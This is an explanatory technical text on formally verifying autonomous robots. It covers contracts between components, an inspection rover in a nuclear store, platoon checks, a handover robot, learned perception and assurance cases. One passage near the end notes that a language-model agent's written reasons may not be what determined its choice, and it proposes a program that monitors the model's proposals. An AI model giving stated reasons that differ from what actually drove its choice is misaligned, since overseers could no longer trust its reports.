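Both implications hold, since a position within 0.5 m of the truth is also within 1 m. If the scanner sees two walls, localisation eventually produces a good enough estimate, the agent then eventually orders a move, and navigation eventually completes it, so the robot stops within 0.25 m of a waypoint on the approved route. Formally, this result is A_localisation ⇒ ◇G_navigation. If localisation could only guarantee 2 m, the three component results would still be true, but the first implication would fail and the conclusion would no longer follow.

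Navigation also needs the robot's position, which the chain leaves out. It therefore depends on both localisation and the agent, and their guarantees together must imply its assumption. Luckcuck and colleagues have a rule for this case, but it requires outputs to persist once produced, so that all the inputs are available at the same time, and they leave the user to ensure that they do. Doing so takes some care on a moving robot, because a position estimate goes out of date. If the robot travels at 1 m/s while the agent deliberates for a second, an estimate that was 0.5 m out can become 1.5 m out.

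A later paper by Dennis, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, has a similar premise in its rules: while a module runs, any fact that doesn't involve the variables the module updates stays true. This premise is reasonable for a map of the building but not for the position of a rolling robot.

Circular assumptions are a more serious danger. Suppose localisation is accurate only if the robot drives slowly, and navigation drives slowly only if the position is accurate:

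slow ⇒ accurate, and accurate ⇒ slow

Both contracts hold for a robot that is always moving fast with an inaccurate position estimate, because neither assumption is ever true, so they can't establish that the robot is slow or that its estimate is accurate. A sound argument needs a starting point and an order in time. For instance, if the robot starts slowly from a known position, low speed at one step ensures accuracy at the next, and accuracy at one step ensures low speed at the next, then both properties hold at every step. Contracts that promise a property only "eventually" are too loose for this argument. Luckcuck and colleagues exclude circular contracts from their method.

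### An inspection rover in a nuclear waste store

Luckcuck and colleagues tried their method on a simulated rover that has to inspect 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store, take a radiation reading at each, and return to the entrance. They adapted an existing simulation, added an agent written in Gwendolen, and merged the software by hand into four components.

Localisation sends an estimated position to Navigation, which signals the agent when the rover reaches a location. The agent sends `move` commands to Navigation and `inspect` commands to the Radiation Sensor. The sensor component sorts readings into three categories, with green below 120, orange from 120 up to 250, and red for anything higher.

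| Component | What it guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It outputs exactly one estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | It reports arrival at a point exactly when the agent has ordered a move there and the estimated position is there | 47 simulation runs |
| Agent | It chooses the right order (see below) | Model checking with AJPF |
| Radiation Sensor | After an order to inspect a waypoint, it marks the waypoint as inspected and assigns the right colour | Hand proof about a short program that models the component |

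The agent's contract assumes only that the colour is green, orange or red. In words, it guarantees that:

1. if the rover is at a waypoint, has inspected it and found no dangerous radiation, the agent orders a move to the next waypoint, or to the exit if there is none;
2. if the rover is at a waypoint and has not inspected it, the agent orders an inspection;
3. if the colour is orange or red, or no waypoints remain, the agent orders a move to the exit.

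The contract is in first-order logic, which can refer to all waypoints at once. AJPF's property language can't, so the team translated the contract by hand into separate properties for each waypoint. "At waypoint 4" became "the agent believes it was going to 4 and that the move succeeded". With shortened names, the first guarantee for waypoint 4 is

□((B going(4) ∧ B arrived ∧ ¬B danger) ⇒ ◇B going(5))

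The contract requires an order to move, but this property requires only the belief `going(5)`, which the agent records just before it gives the order.

The first translation of the second guarantee contained an error. It required the agent to perform `inspect` at some point after arriving at each waypoint. The action doesn't include a waypoint number, so an agent that skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5 would have satisfied the property for both. AJPF couldn't have reported the problem, because the agent satisfied the weaker property. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed the error and verified another version, which uses the belief that the agent records after each inspection. They report no errors in the agent program itself.

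The team made the property for waypoint 4 above more general by dropping the condition that the rover has already inspected the waypoint. The property then requires the rover to continue to waypoint 5 if it believes there is no danger when it arrives at 4, even if the inspection then reveals red radiation. But the agent's plans send the rover to the exit in that case. The check should therefore fail unless the checker's environment excludes such a late warning, and the account of the check doesn't describe that environment.

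### Are they the right contracts?

A component can satisfy its contract and still break the system's requirements. One requirement is for the rover to inspect every waypoint as long as the radiation is not red, but its contract requires it to go to the exit when the radiation is orange. A rover that finds orange radiation at waypoint 3 follows its contract and leaves the other nine uninspected. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that engineers have to validate contracts against the requirements.

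In the printed formula for the third guarantee, the condition "there is no waypoint i + 1" mistakenly applies to every number i instead of only the current waypoint. There is no waypoint 13, so the condition is always true for i = 12, and the formula requires the rover to head for the exit at all times. The AJPF properties don't contain this mistake, because the team wrote them separately to match the intended meaning. But with only an informal link between contract and check, a mistake in the properties could equally have gone unnoticed even if the contract was correct.

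For Navigation, the team sent the rover to random places and compared its goal with its true position in the simulator. It stopped 21.4 cm away on average, 8 cm at best and 43 cm at worst. Luckcuck and colleagues had set a tolerance of 25 cm in each coordinate and concluded that Navigation meets its contract. The average supports this, but the worst run was outside the tolerance even on the diagonal, which allows about 35 cm. If only that one run failed, and failures are independent, a rover with the same failure rate would miss at least one of 12 waypoints in about 23% of missions. (The reported standard deviation of 4 mm can't be right, since the best and worst runs alone imply at least 3.7 cm. It is probably a misprint for 4 cm.)

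The simulated sensors had no noise, so these runs don't show how the rover handles noisy readings. For the same reason, the team reviewed Localisation's code instead of testing it. They confirmed that the message format allows only one position at a time.

Joining Navigation and the Radiation Sensor to the agent gives the system property that the agent's guarantee eventually holds if there is exactly one estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative. The side condition was easy to prove because the colour is one of the three by definition. Data flows in a loop from the agent to Navigation and back, but the assumptions are not circular, because Navigation assumes something only about Localisation and the agent only about the colour.

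Such undemanding assumptions support only a weak conclusion. A localisation component that always reported the entrance would satisfy its contract, because it would always report exactly one position. A rover whose wheels never turned would satisfy Navigation's contract as long as it never reported arriving. It therefore doesn't follow that the rover eventually inspects every waypoint, and Luckcuck and colleagues claim only that the agent's guarantees support that requirement.

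Luckcuck and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied their rules to another rover. An earlier project had started from the requirement that the battery never runs out and proved that the component contracts imply it. Luckcuck and colleagues instead worked forwards from the contracts, and could show only that the rover recharges fully when it needs to.

Contracts also make components easier to replace. If someone changes the agent, such as by patching a plan, the argument about the whole system still holds as long as the new agent satisfies the old contract. To demonstrate this, the team rewrote the rover's agent in Dafny and proved its guarantees there. But the printed Dafny condition is weaker than the contract requires, because it accepts a move to any waypoint rather than only the *next* one.

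### Two proofs about the same vehicles

Sometimes two tools have to analyse the same system because neither can handle all of it. Dennis describes a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. AJPF can check the agents that decide when a vehicle joins, but it can't express time limits. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, can check the timing, but the full agent programs are beyond it.

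The team therefore used two simplified models. For AJPF, it kept the agent program and replaced the vehicle and its communications with unconstrained inputs. For UPPAAL, it kept the timing of the vehicles and messages and reduced each agent to a small automaton. The checks established that:

- a vehicle that wants to join never starts the manoeuvre unless it believes that it has received the leader's confirmation (AJPF);
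- if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has made room (UPPAAL).

Together they indicate that a vehicle never starts to join before there is room. This also assumes that a vehicle believes it has received an agreement only if it really has. A vehicle that took a forged or misread message for an agreement would satisfy the AJPF property and still try to join where there was no gap.

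### Proof, simulation and experiment on one task

The rover study used a different method for each component. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) instead applied three methods to the same task and compared the results. The robot, BERT 2, hands an object to a person who is helping it assemble a table. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is taking its weight.

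| Method | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking with PRISM | Every path through a model of about 300 lines, written by hand | The model leaves out most physical detail and human behaviour |
| Simulation | The robot's real code with a simulated person | It covers only a sample of situations |
| Experiment | The real robot with real people | Cost and safety allow only a few trials |

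The PRISM model isn't a BDI program, but the comparison would work the same way for one. Webster and colleagues began with the proportion of handovers that succeed, because they could see disagreements in a number that they would miss in a yes-or-no answer. They set targets of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. They compared the model with the simulation first, to learn as much as possible before the more expensive experiments.

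The methods initially disagreed. Webster and colleagues list three possible causes: an inaccurate model of the system, an incorrectly formalised requirement, and an error in a tool. They used the disagreements to correct their models and repeated the comparison until all three methods agreed.

The team had no measurements of the sensors, so in the PRISM model it assumed that each was right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three sensors recognise a ready person in one reading is 0.95³ ≈ 86%, which meets the laboratory target but not the factory one. A second independent reading raises the chance to about 98%, which meets both. But a gaze sensor that misses someone once, perhaps because of their glasses, may well miss them again. The model only calculates the consequences of the team's assumptions, but experiments can measure how often such repeated errors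 happen.

The other detail is the formula for the requirement that the robot must hand over the object if the person is ready:

□(sensors_ok ⇒ ◇handover_successful)

Here `sensors_ok` is short for the state the robot enters when all three sensors report that the person is ready. If the person is ready but the gaze sensor doesn't detect it, the formula requires nothing, though an observer in the laboratory would count this as a failure. Like an internal property, the formula refers to the robot's information about the person rather than to the person's actual state.

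Agreement between methods is good evidence only to the extent that their assumptions differ. Webster and colleagues focused on people who know the robot and want the handover to succeed, and in the PRISM model the person never loses interest. If three methods all assume a cooperative person, they can agree and still be wrong about a distracted one.

### When a neural network supplies the percepts

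A contract can include the bridging assumption that the rover's contracts lack. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a chain in which a detector reports obstacles, a planner produces routes, and an agent chooses the shortest. The detector's contract guarantees that if an obstacle is really at a point, the detector reports it. The planner and agent proofs depend on this guarantee, but Cardoso and colleagues expect engineers to test the detector rather than prove anything about it, because it may contain a learned component.

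Combining BDI agents with machine learning is becoming common. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) report in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that dozens of new frameworks combine them every year, often using learned models for perceptual tasks that are hard to handle with symbols.

A test on sample images produces an error rate, such as one missed obstacle in 1,000. The guarantee that the detector reports *every* obstacle is then false, and the logical rule for joining contracts no longer applies. Probabilities can replace it. If p₁, p₂, … are the chances that each component breaks its contract during a mission, then

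P(the combined guarantee fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + …

If the detector fails in at most 1% of missions and navigation in at most 2%, the combined guarantee fails in at most 3%, whether or not the failures are independent. A verified agent adds nothing to this sum if the premises of its proof hold, but a better proof about the agent can't reduce the 3%. The agent proof is still necessary, because without it even a robot with perfect percepts might choose the wrong action.

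The sum can grow quickly. If the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a mission has 200 obstacles, the detector alone contributes up to 20%. For the hospital robot, with a 2% error rate and 50 decisions per shift, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A tighter limit requires knowing how the errors cluster.

The error rate in the contract must also be the proportion of images containing a person that the network reports as "clear", measured in conditions like those in which the robot will work. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if a person appears in only 1% of corridor images, a network that always reports "clear" is 99% accurate and misses everybody.

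The agent's own reasoning can't make up for this. Agiollo and Omicini describe a belief revision function that keeps new percepts from logically contradicting a BDI agent's existing beliefs, but a false "clear" usually doesn't contradict any of them. None of the six questions that organise their survey is about error rates. They cover which parts of the agent use learning, which models they use, how the models learn, and whether working software exists.

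Cardoso and colleagues suggest that confidence in a system grows when engineers apply several methods to each component. In their example, engineers can use testing, simulation and formal proof on the planner and the agent, but only testing on the detector. They don't give a way to calculate confidence for the whole system, and Luckcuck and colleagues still list this as future work in a version of the compositional paper dated August 2026.

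Language models make an agent's reasoning harder to check. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) compares the beliefs of a BDI agent to a language-model agent's memory and record of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and calls to software tools. An engineer can read all of these if the system stores them. But a checker can explore every case in a BDI program because fixed rules determine which plans a belief makes available, and a language model has no such rules to examine. It may produce different plans from the same memory, and the reasons it writes down may not be what determined its choice. Nowaczyk recommends letting the model propose beliefs and plans while the surrounding program adopts and monitors them under explicit rules. A verifier could then treat the proposals as unconstrained percepts and prove, for example,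 that the program never carries out a plan that has failed a safety check, though the proof would not show that the proposals are good.

### The agent proof in an assurance case

In a 2022 paper on explainable autonomy, Luckcuck and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for robots in hazardous places. A BDI agent would make the executive decisions, such as where to go next, and machine learning would be confined to narrow functions such as classifying images. They proposed this design with the nuclear industry in mind but had not yet built it. Luckcuck had earlier helped write principles for autonomous systems with staff of the UK's nuclear regulator.

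In their design, all of the robot's information passes through or is copied to a central unit, which contains the agent and a program that explains its decisions. This program stores raw sensor data next to the beliefs that the agent derived from it. If the rover avoids a waypoint because it believes there is an obstacle, the program can show the operator the image, so the operator can check whether the belief was right. Such records could provide evidence for a bridging assumption, which a proof about the agent can't. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a certain place, and the agent would try out the order internally without moving, though each question tests only one case.

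Regulators often expect an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. For the inspection rover, a proof about the agent can supply part of that argument. AJPF checked that whenever the agent believes the radiation is red, it eventually believes it is going to the exit.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
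| An agent that believes the radiation is red eventually sets the exit as its destination | The AJPF proof, if the rover runs the same program and interpreter and receives only percept sequences that the checker explored |
| The rover leaves when the radiation really is red | Also evidence that the sensor measures correctly, that the classification reaches the agent as a belief, that the agent orders the move, and that Navigation carries it out |
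| The rover leaves before the radiation damages it | Also time limits for every component and data on how much radiation the rover can withstand |

The agent proof alone supports only the claim in the top row, and an assurance case should state that claim with its conditions. A reader who sees only "formally verified to leave when radiation is high" would probably assume the claim in the bottom row.
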